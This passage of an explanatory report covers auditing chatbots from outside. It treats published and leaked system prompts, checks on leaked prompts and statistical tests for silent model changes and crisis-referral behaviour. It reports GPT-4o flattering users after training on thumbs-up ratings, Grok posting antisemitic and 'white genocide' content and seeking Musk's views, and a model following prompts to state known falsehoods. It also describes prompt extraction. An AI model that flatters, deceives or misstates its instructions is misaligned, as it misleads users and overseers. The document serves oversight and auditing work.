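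The May incident left a much poorer record. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by Neowin (2025), xAI said that someone had modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quoted the company's admission that the change had circumvented code review. xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok" (IT-Online).

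The new repository did not include the instruction that had caused the trouble. It opened with a single commit and no history, as a commenter complained under isaacfrond's forum post *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*. The commenter added that nothing proved the published files were the ones in use. Grok had recited an alleged version of the instruction to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against trusting a chatbot about its own instructions. DiResta, a researcher of online propaganda, wondered at the time whether the promise was "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk.

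In July the repository itself was misleading. Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that over the July 4 weekend xAI had changed the public prompt to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Days later Grok was posting antisemitic messages, which made the change an obvious suspect to anyone watching the repository. But the prompt text that xAI itself blamed included a sentence telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the published history and found that this sentence had never been there.

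xAI had been updating the repository by hand, which makes carelessness a plausible explanation, and Willison urged the company to automate it. Whatever the reason, six or seven weeks after promising to show every change, xAI had failed to show the one it considered important. An investigator who relied on the repository would have concluded that this sentence was never in Grok's prompt.

The repository worked better later that month. xAI found that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's views when asked for its opinion, and that when asked for its surname it was picking up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The company added instructions against both and published them. Willison's post *xAI* (2025) links to the individual commits, including a later one that added three words. Reporters also used the published rules. In January 2026 *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls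 have “good intent”*, an Ars Technica article, quoted two-month-old safety rules from the repository that prohibited help with child sexual abuse material but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women.

xAI appears to have stopped updating its prompt repository after November 18, 2025. Its GitHub page shows no later update to the repository, although it shows work on three other projects on September 10, 2026. By August 2026 the company was selling Grok 4.6, as xAI (2026) announced. xAI very likely changed its prompts during those almost ten months, which included the release of at least one new model. The repository is therefore best treated as an incomplete record of 2025, and the lack of later updates is not evidence that the prompts stayed the same.

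### GPT-4o and the wrong culprit

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to praise nearly anything its users said. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the system message used at launch had unintended effects and that the company had now "found an antidote". Willison asked whether anyone had saved the prompts. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous extractor of prompts, had copies from before and after the fix. Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

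The older prompt told ChatGPT to "try to match the user’s vibe", while the newer one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". McLaughlin's message supported the seemingly obvious conclusion that OpenAI had asked for flattery, got it, and then removed the request.

That conclusion was wrong. OpenAI later said that the phrase had not caused the problem, and that the new prompt was a stopgap while it rolled back the updated model. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The leaked prompts were apparently genuine, but they came from before and after the repair. To find the cause, Willison would have needed a prompt from before the flattery began. With an archive like the one he later built for Claude, he could have dated the phrase in seconds and ruled it out as the cause.

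OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on May 2, 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which attributed the problem to training. Among other changes, the company had started to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, and this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to communicate proactively about future updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not. Investigators can check later updates against this promise, but it refers to models, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would announce an edit to the system prompt alone.

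### Checking a leak

alphasignalai reports in *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* that Pliny posted what he described as the full Fable 5 prompt, 1,585 lines long, within about a day of the model's release. A copy in Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* has only about 200 lines, yet it includes a block on web search that Anthropic's published version lacks. Both copies could be genuine, since one person may have left out the tool descriptions or had different features switched on.

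A language model asked for its instructions may recite them or may write something that only sounds right. Repeating the extraction in new conversations helps, because invented text tends to vary while a real prompt should come back almost word for word. But a model can also repeat itself because it is copying from another source. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, refused to show its prompt. The user asked whether the prompt told it to refuse, and it answered "Yes". Willison first took this as a sign of new secrecy, but it then emerged that the app might be failing to display certain formatting tags. He later added that when Heavy did produce a prompt, it might have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell. Turning off web search prevents the model from copying a prompt it finds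 online, and the answer to a leading question like the user's should not be treated as evidence.

Comparing prompts extracted from several people's accounts guards against hoaxes and against text that comes from one user's saved preferences. The people have to work separately, since someone who has read the first leak may unconsciously correct their own copy to match it. Differences between copies are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic uses several versions of its prompt at once and two honest people can extract different texts on the same afternoon. Each copy needs a note of the date, plan, app and enabled features.

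Checking whether the model behaves as the text suggests also helps, especially when the predicted behavior is unusual. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample exchange in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognizes Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request and got the same offer in nearly the same words. Hardly any model would produce that by chance, so the passage must have been in use. A text that only matches behavior already publicly known is much weaker evidence. After a day of headlines about Grok and South Africa, a hoaxer or Grok itself could have written a matching instruction. Even a genuine prompt that matches the behavior may not be its cause, as was the case with GPT-4o.

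When a provider publishes part of its prompt, investigators can compare the leak with that part. The passages Breunig quotes from the leaked Fable 5.1 prompt on lists, banned words and self-harm match Anthropic's page. This is some evidence that the leak is real, but a forger could have copied the public page and made up the rest, so the leak's storage rules still need separate confirmation.

A provider could also tell its model to misdescribe the prompt. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, followed system prompts that asked for knowingly false statements more often than recent Claude models did. A model's denial that it has some instruction is therefore even weaker evidence than its recital of the prompt.

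### Who publishes prompts in late 2026

Anthropic is the only large provider that still publishes up-to-date prompts for its chat apps, though only in part. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited both Anthropic and xAI with publishing prompts. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish its prompts, and xAI's neglected repository supports that claim.

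Coding tools are a partial exception. xAI released the source code of its coding tool Grok Build in July 2026, and Willison found the main prompt among the files. Willison (2026) also quoted the base instructions that OpenAI's Codex gives GPT-5.5. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code, where in April 2026 it added and then withdrew the 100-word limit on replies.

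Outsiders depend on leaks to see the system prompts of ChatGPT, Gemini and current versions of Grok. The largest collection covered all three, along with Claude, in autumn 2026. Trendshift's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks* lists 22 contributors to it. Volunteers update the collection when they choose to, so the date on a file shows when somebody extracted the prompt, and the provider may have changed it weeks earlier.

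## Statistical tests for whether a model has changed

Many changes to models appear in no document or leaked prompt. If a provider retrains a model, stores its weights less precisely or moves it to other chips, outsiders can detect the change only from the model's outputs. An investigator can look for such changes by sending the same prompts on two dates and testing whether the replies differ by more than chance would explain. The tests range from benchmarks that would cost hundreds of dollars a year per model to a one-letter prompt that costs 14 cents.

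### The two-sample question

For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, every possible reply has some probability, and these probabilities together form a distribution. Call the distribution P in March and Q in June. Outsiders can't see either one, but each time they send the prompt they draw one sample from it. A two-sample test uses those samples to decide between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: P = Q \qquad H_1: P \neq Q$$

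With several prompts, H<sub>0</sub> is that the distributions match on every prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that the same test can check whether a company that hosts a model serves what it advertises, if P comes from the model's published weights and Q from the company. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this problem, called substitution, from change at an endpoint that the provider considers the same model throughout. Most of the research is about substitution, but many of its methods work for both problems.

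A test reduces the two sets of samples to one number, the statistic, which grows as the sets diverge. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if P and Q are the same. Testers choose a cutoff in advance, often 5%, and reject H<sub>0</sub> when the p-value falls below it, so the cutoff is also the rate of false alarms. A test's power, its chance of detecting a real change, depends on the size of the change and the number of samples, so a high p-value may only mean that the tester collected too few replies.

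A permutation test calculates the p-value from the samples. If nothing changed between March and June, the "March" and "June" labels on the replies are arbitrary. A program pools the replies, splits them at random into two new groups, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original. This works for any kind of distribution, but the two sets have to be comparable in everything except date. If the March replies were collected on quiet nights and the June replies on busy afternoons, the test might detect the difference in server load.

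### Repeated benchmarks

In the best-known comparison over time, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American reported the drop in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

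A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that every number in the test was prime. Its authors tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", with neither really checking for divisors. They concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that the data did not show a loss of ability.

Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 labeled 99.7% of the numbers composite, which explains its score of about half. The March score of 84% is harder to explain if the model always guessed "prime", since that would score 50%. The choice of composites may account for some of this discrepancy. The critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and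 colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, including obviously even numbers such as 16,450.

The code test has a similar weakness, because the scoring method can determine whether GPT-4 appears to have declined or improved. The share of its answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June model wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the non-code text removed from the same answers, the share that ran rose from 52% to 70%.

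The critics' distinction between ability and behavior matters less for protective behavior, because a model that could still give a crisis number but no longer does has lost the protection. Chen and colleagues also asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labeled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June. GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%, a difference of only six answers, and an exact test that treats the two sets as independent gives a p-value of about 0.10. Counting refusals alone would not have shown that GPT-4's replies to these questions also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals.

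Any comparison of a model over time needs to measure how often answers change when the same version is run twice. "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" measured this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, so random variation doesn't explain most of the difference.

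The study showed how far behavior can move between versions, but it did not uncover an undisclosed change, because OpenAI offered both snapshots under different names. Finding an undisclosed change requires running the test constantly, which gets expensive with benchmarks. According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

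### Comparing whole texts

Gao and colleagues dropped the scoring of answers and compared the texts themselves. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), depends on a kernel, a function *k* that measures how similar two texts are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')]+\mathbb{E}[k(q,q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here *p* and *p′* are two replies drawn from P, and *q* and *q′* are two drawn from Q. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. "Call 988 now" and "Call someone now" match at two positions out of three, if each word is one token. Suppose two March replies match at 2.4 positions on average, two June replies at 2.2, and a March and a June reply at 1.5. The MMD is then 2.4 + 2.2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.6. If the model had not changed, replies from different months would match as often as replies from the same month, and the result would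 be near zero.

Researchers tried the test on open models, whose weights anyone can download, after altering the models in known ways. They asked each model to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia and took an average of ten samples per snippet. With these 250 replies, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). It also usually detected a brief round of further training, even when the training data was computer code and the test used Wikipedia text.

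In summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints at nine companies hosting Meta's Llama models failed the test. An endpoint passed if it matched Meta's weights at either of two common levels of precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Liang, one of the researchers, disclosed that he is a cofounder of Together AI, which did not see the results before publication.

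Some of the deviations were large. Measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But MMD only weakly predicted differences in quality, explaining about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed on a set of coding problems. An investigator who finds a large MMD still doesn't know whether users would notice the difference.

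*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random with a 5% cutoff. The distance between two genuine copies of the same model could also be large if they ran on different serving software, even at a reputable host. A rejection in the Llama audit therefore shows that an endpoint's outputs differed from the reference, but not that the host had lowered the model's quality to save money.

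Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, also compare texts, but through measurable features such as word count, emotional tone and perplexity, a score for how predictable another language model finds the text. For each feature they run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is the widest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_x |F_1(x)-F_2(x)|$$

If 70% of the March replies but only 40% of the June replies have fewer than 100 words, and the gap is no wider at any other length, *D* is 0.3. Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent features and a 5% cutoff for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which Dima and colleagues use, divides the cutoff by the number of tests.

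In one study, five OpenAI models wrote thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. Perplexity, word count and tone distinguished the models well, while readability sometimes failed to. The study then mixed one model's output with its successor's to simulate an update during sample collection. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the perplexity test detected a rise in the successor's share from 1% to 5%, but not from 0% to 1%.

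Comparing word counts requires many texts, which are expensive to generate, but the result is easy to interpret. A drop in word count shows directly that replies got shorter, whereas the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) only measures how far apart two sets of texts are. The same approach could use a feature that matters for safety, such as whether a reply contains a crisis line number.

### Logprob tracking

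Some endpoints return log probabilities (logprobs) along with the text. A logprob is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a possible next token. Even a one-token reply may come with logprobs for the 20 most likely candidates, given to several decimal places. Chauvin and colleagues therefore send a single letter, "x", ask for one token, and record only the logprobs.

The numbers vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding on busy servers, so a simple check for equality would raise constant alarms. They treat the logprobs as samples instead. For each token *i*, they average its logprob over *N* requests in each period. The statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages, taken over all *n* tokens that appeared in either period:

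$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then supplies the p-value, which is the share of *B* shuffles with a statistic at least as large as *S*:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)}\ge S\}$$

An invented example with two tokens and three requests per month is small enough to work out by hand.

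| Request | Logprob of "Hello" | Logprob of "It" |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| March 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 |
| March 3 | −0.48 | −1.22 |
| June 1 | −0.60 | −1.05 |
| June 2 | −0.62 | −1.03 |
| June 3 | −0.58 | −1.07 |

The averages for "Hello" are −0.50 in March and −0.60 in June, a difference of 0.10. For "It" they are −1.20 and −1.05, a difference of 0.15. So *S* = (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125.

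Six requests can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Swapping March 3 with June 1, for instance, gives differences of 0.02 and about 0.037, and a statistic of only 0.028. Every March value lies on one side of every June value, so no division gives a larger statistic than the real one, and only the division with the March and June labels exchanged gives an equal one. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

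That p-value is above the usual cutoff, even though the two months' results don't overlap. With three requests from each month, the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With four from each month, there are 70 ways to divide the requests into two equal groups, and the minimum p-value is about 0.03. With ten from each month, there are 184,756 ways. Requests cost almost nothing, so an investigator can easily send more.

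Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to compare methods. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by training it further, deleting some of its weights or adding noise to them, in steps from tiny to drastic. They applied it to five open models and scored each method by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher statistic than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

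| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. Logprob tracking's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the margins of error overlap, but the difference in price is clear. Logprob tracking was also more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while Model Equality Testing required the deletion of half. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of retraining that alters the weights very little. Chauvin and colleagues designed both logprob tracking and the benchmark, and the models they tested had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than a large commercial system.

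### Four months of hourly checks

The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 endpoints. They compared each day's 24 hourly replies with the previous day's, and flagged a change when *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They flagged 37 changes across 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
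|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37. Most of these endpoints belong to hosting companies, which choose their own hardware, software and precision. Anyone can download the weights and check what they are, but doing so doesn't reveal those choices.

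The absence of detected changes in OpenAI's endpoints is probably not luck. They were monitored for a combined 6.9 years, and at the study's average rate, about six changes would be expected in that time. If changes occur independently, the chance of seeing none is roughly 1 in 400. The finding applies only to changes large enough to pass a strict threshold, and only to OpenAI's API. GPT-4o changed once on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so a customer's experience of an OpenAI model may depend on who hosts it.

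The researchers contacted four providers. xAI and Fireworks never replied, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it regularly makes changes. No provider confirmed or denied a specific change, so the study has no firm count of its false alarms. Nebius's answer makes it likely that at least some of the seven changes detected there were real.

### Prompts on the edge between two tokens

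Logprob tracking works only where the provider returns logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

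Suppose only two tokens matter and the leader's score is ahead by a gap *d*. At temperature *T*, the leader's probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose an update moves the gap between two tied tokens by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take many thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%. At 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces only one.

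A low temperature instead hides small changes when one token is the clear favorite. If that token's logit leads by 1.00, a model at temperature 0.01 picks it practically every time, so an update that cuts the lead to 0.99 has no visible effect on the output.

How easy a small change is to detect depends on the signal compared with the random noise of sampling. For two tokens and a small shift δ in the gap, the squared ratio of signal to noise works out as

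$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

When two tokens are tied, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. When one token is clearly favored, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the ratio goes to zero. The researchers prove this for vocabularies of any size and call it a phase transition.

Exact ties in the scores are common, even though they should almost never occur. They probably arise because chips round the scores and server load shifts them slightly. A method called B3IT finds these ties without any knowledge of the model. It sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. Later checks repeat five of these prompts three times each and compare the answers with the reference.

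Averaging over several prompts is necessary because a single prompt is unreliable. If a model is equally likely to return either of two tokens for a tied prompt, three draws will all match a quarter of the time, and the tie will seem to have vanished.

On TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The closest text-only alternative, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. They searched only inexpensive endpoints, so the result is weak evidence about the most capable models. The search failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token the user saw was not the first one the model generated.

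They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. In January 2026 the company had begun redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a newer and much larger one. This change was disclosed, but detecting it shows that the method can catch a real replacement on a commercial service.

### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

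A 5% cutoff suits a single comparison, but applied every hour for a year, it would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, in which the tester tries to limit false alarms and detect real changes quickly. Improving one usually worsens the other. The 189-endpoint study's threshold of 12 standard deviations kept false alarms down but must have missed some smaller changes. In the B3IT study, a shift had to last at least four days to count, which adds four days to the detection lag, the time between a change going live and outsiders documenting it.

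*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that accumulates evidence of change over repeated checks. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests and converts the replies into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A permutation test compares these vectors with a baseline. The system then combines the p-values using e-values, which work like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the model has changed. If it hasn't, the gambler can't expect to profit. For a properly built sequence of bets starting from $1, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks.

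In trials on a self-hosted server, the system detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On commercial endpoints for the model Kimi K2 in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's version raised an alarm, while the version hosted by Moonshot, the model's creator, never did. An endpoint that is always unstable, like DeepInfra's, is hard to monitor because a deliberate change would not stand out from the others.

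Gradual releases also make testing difficult, because a provider may try a new version on only a tenth of its traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, looks for the odd replies within a batch. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts for an overall difference in temperature, because honest hosts use different default settings, and counts the replies that remain extremely surprising. The threshold comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

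With 200 requests, the method in *API-TAIL* detected a 10% share of foreign replies at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When the researchers adapted Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it detected nothing. In one setting, the *API-TAIL* method never detected a 10% share of replies from the previous release of the same model. It also requires a copy of the weights, so it can't be used on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

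For those models, the most practical recent method may be the one in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which asks a model to pick a letter, number or color from a short list. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With five such questions and 250 requests in total, the test distinguished most pairs among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for less than five cents per audit. The researchers designed it to catch resellers who secretly substitute cheaper models, but an investigator could also store an endpoint's fingerprint and compare it with a later one.

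The test can be too sensitive for some purposes. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, even minor configuration changes led it to reject a model that was exactly the one advertised. Such a rejection is a false alarm when checking for fraud, but may be a useful finding when tracking provider-side changes.

### What an alarm leaves open

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change, so an outside observer could mistake a change in hardware or text processing for a retrained model. When Stability Monitor raised an alarm about the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a trivial change in how the software splits text.

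Most of the statistics also don't show the direction of a change. *S* and the MMD measure distance, so swapping the March and June replies gives the same result. If a provider removed a protection and later restored it exactly, the tests would detect two changes of the same size, and someone would have to read the replies to tell which change had removed the protection.

A monitor can also miss the weakening of a safety protection. If a provider makes its self-harm filter less sensitive, the replies to prompts such as the letter "x" or a request to pick a color stay the same, because the filter never acted on them. These prompts can detect retraining because it usually shifts the whole model a little. Filters and routers act only on certain messages, but they handle many of the conversations in which protection matters most. The logprob study detected no changes at OpenAI, but this does not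 rule out changes to how ChatGPT treats people in distress.

The study also covered only the API. Chat apps don't show logprobs or let users set the temperature, so logprob tracking and B3IT can't be used there. Nor can API results be assumed to apply to the app. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked at seven providers that offer both an API and a chat app, and found that none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used. Regुlar testing of the API may carry some legal risk too, since six of the nine providers they examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

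Still, a cheap monitor can help narrow down when a model changed. If it raises an alarm on June 12, an investigator can run a more expensive test of crisis referrals that week and compare the results with earlier ones. But this only works if earlier results exist, and the monitor will miss some of the changes that matter most. The investigator therefore also needs to test the app itself on a regular schedule, using messages that call for a referral.

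## Designing a repeated test of a protective behavior

In a repeated test, an investigator sends the same prompts to a model at set intervals, in rounds called waves, and measures how often a protective behavior appears. The investigator should make every design choice before the first wave. Someone who decides how to define the behavior, which prompts to use or where to set the alarm threshold after seeing the replies can find a decline in almost any data, usually without meaning to.

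### Define the behavior

"Responds safely to a user in crisis" is too vague to score. For *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of crisis support, researchers had raters label single chatbot messages as safe, ambiguous or unsafe. The raters agreed so rarely that the researchers withdrew the measure. They judged agreement by kappa, which compares the observed share of agreement, *p<sub>o</sub>*, with the share expected by chance, *p<sub>e</sub>*:

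$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa matters most when one answer is very common. If two people each find a referral in 90 of 100 replies, they will agree on about 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so agreeing on 90 gives a kappa of only 0.44. The withdrawn measure had a kappa between 0.03 and 0.05.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, did much better with a concrete definition. They counted as a referral any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation, or to be near another person. One researcher coded 100 replies without seeing the scoring model's answers, and the team kept only the measures on which the researcher and the model agreed well (kappas of 0.68 to 0.88).

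Even a reliable definition can be too broad. "Talk to someone you trust" counts as a referral here, so a chatbot could stop giving the crisis line's number without its referral rate falling. It is safer to record several yes-or-no facts about each reply, such as whether it names a crisis line, gives a number, suggests a friend or asks about the user's safety.

The definition must also specify which reply counts, because a test of first replies alone can miss differences that appear later. Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots and found that the first reply included a referral in 99.7% of conversations. Their simulated user then declined help up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Some chatbots immediately stopped suggesting help, while others almost never stopped. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

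### Fix the prompts and add controls

Two people should also agree on which messages call for the behavior. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), one rater labeled 18 user messages as crisis messages and the other labeled 26. A chatbot that gave referrals for exactly those 18 could score 100% or 69%, depending on whose labels were used.

Nepal and colleagues used 15 opening messages that clinicians adapted from a standard suicide risk scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed active suicidal thoughts and five expressed an intention to act. Covering several levels of severity is important because making a filter less sensitive might change the responses to only the milder messages. The wording must stay identical from wave to wave. Keeping some prompts private also helps, since a provider could train its model on published ones.

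Control prompts help explain a change. Some, such as "This commute is killing me," should never produce a referral. If the model starts answering them with crisis numbers, it has probably become more cautious in general. Other control prompts should produce long, ordinary answers. If those answers get shorter in the same week that referrals fall, a general push for brevity is a more likely cause than a decision about how the model should respond to suicide risk.

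The investigator can also send every prompt to an open-weight model on their own computer. That model stays the same, so a fall in its referral rate would point to a fault in the test.

### Repeat each prompt

The number of replies needed in each wave depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose the referral rate is 90% (*p*<sub>1</sub>) and the investigator wants to detect a fall to 80% (*p*<sub>2</sub>). They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power. With *p̄* as the average of the two rates, the usual formula is

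$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The numerator is (0.99 + 0.42)², or 1.99, and dividing by 0.01 gives 199 replies per wave. Detecting smaller changes takes far more replies. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, includes a calculator for such sample sizes.

| Fall in referral rate | Independent replies per wave |
|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 32 |
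| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 |

A handful of repeats will usually miss even a large change. In simulations for *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, comparing five runs of a prompt with five later runs detected a large difference only 15 to 23% of the time.

The formula assumes independent replies, but repeats of one prompt are not independent evidence about crisis messages in general. Suppose an investigator sends 20 messages ten times each. In March, 18 of them always produce a referral and two never do. In June, two of those 18 no longer produce any. The total has fallen from 180 referrals to 160, and a test that treats all the replies as independent gives a p-value of about 0.005. But only two messages changed, and if changes in either direction were equally likely, both would go the same way half the time.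 The investigator can be confident that the model now treats those two messages differently, but has little evidence about crisis messages outside the test.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a formula from survey research for how much information the repeats lose. With *m* repeats per prompt and a correlation ρ between replies to the same prompt, the design effect is

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+\rho(m-1)$$

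Dividing the number of replies by this figure gives the equivalent number of independent replies. If ρ is 0.5, 20 prompts sent ten times each are equivalent to about 36 independent replies, while 50 prompts sent four times each are equivalent to 80, from the same 200 requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that a similar adjustment for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading benchmark.

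Reusing the same prompts in every wave recovers some of this loss, because the investigator can compare each prompt's results across waves. This cancels out permanent differences between prompts. Miller gives an example in which this comparison reduces the variance by a third.

Some repetition is still necessary, but its benefit shrinks quickly. In another of Miller's examples, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times halves it. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds in that example. Fifty or more prompts with about four repeats each is a sensible starting point.

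Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this alters the behavior being measured. It can also hide small changes that users would still experience at ordinary settings.

### Fix the account and settings

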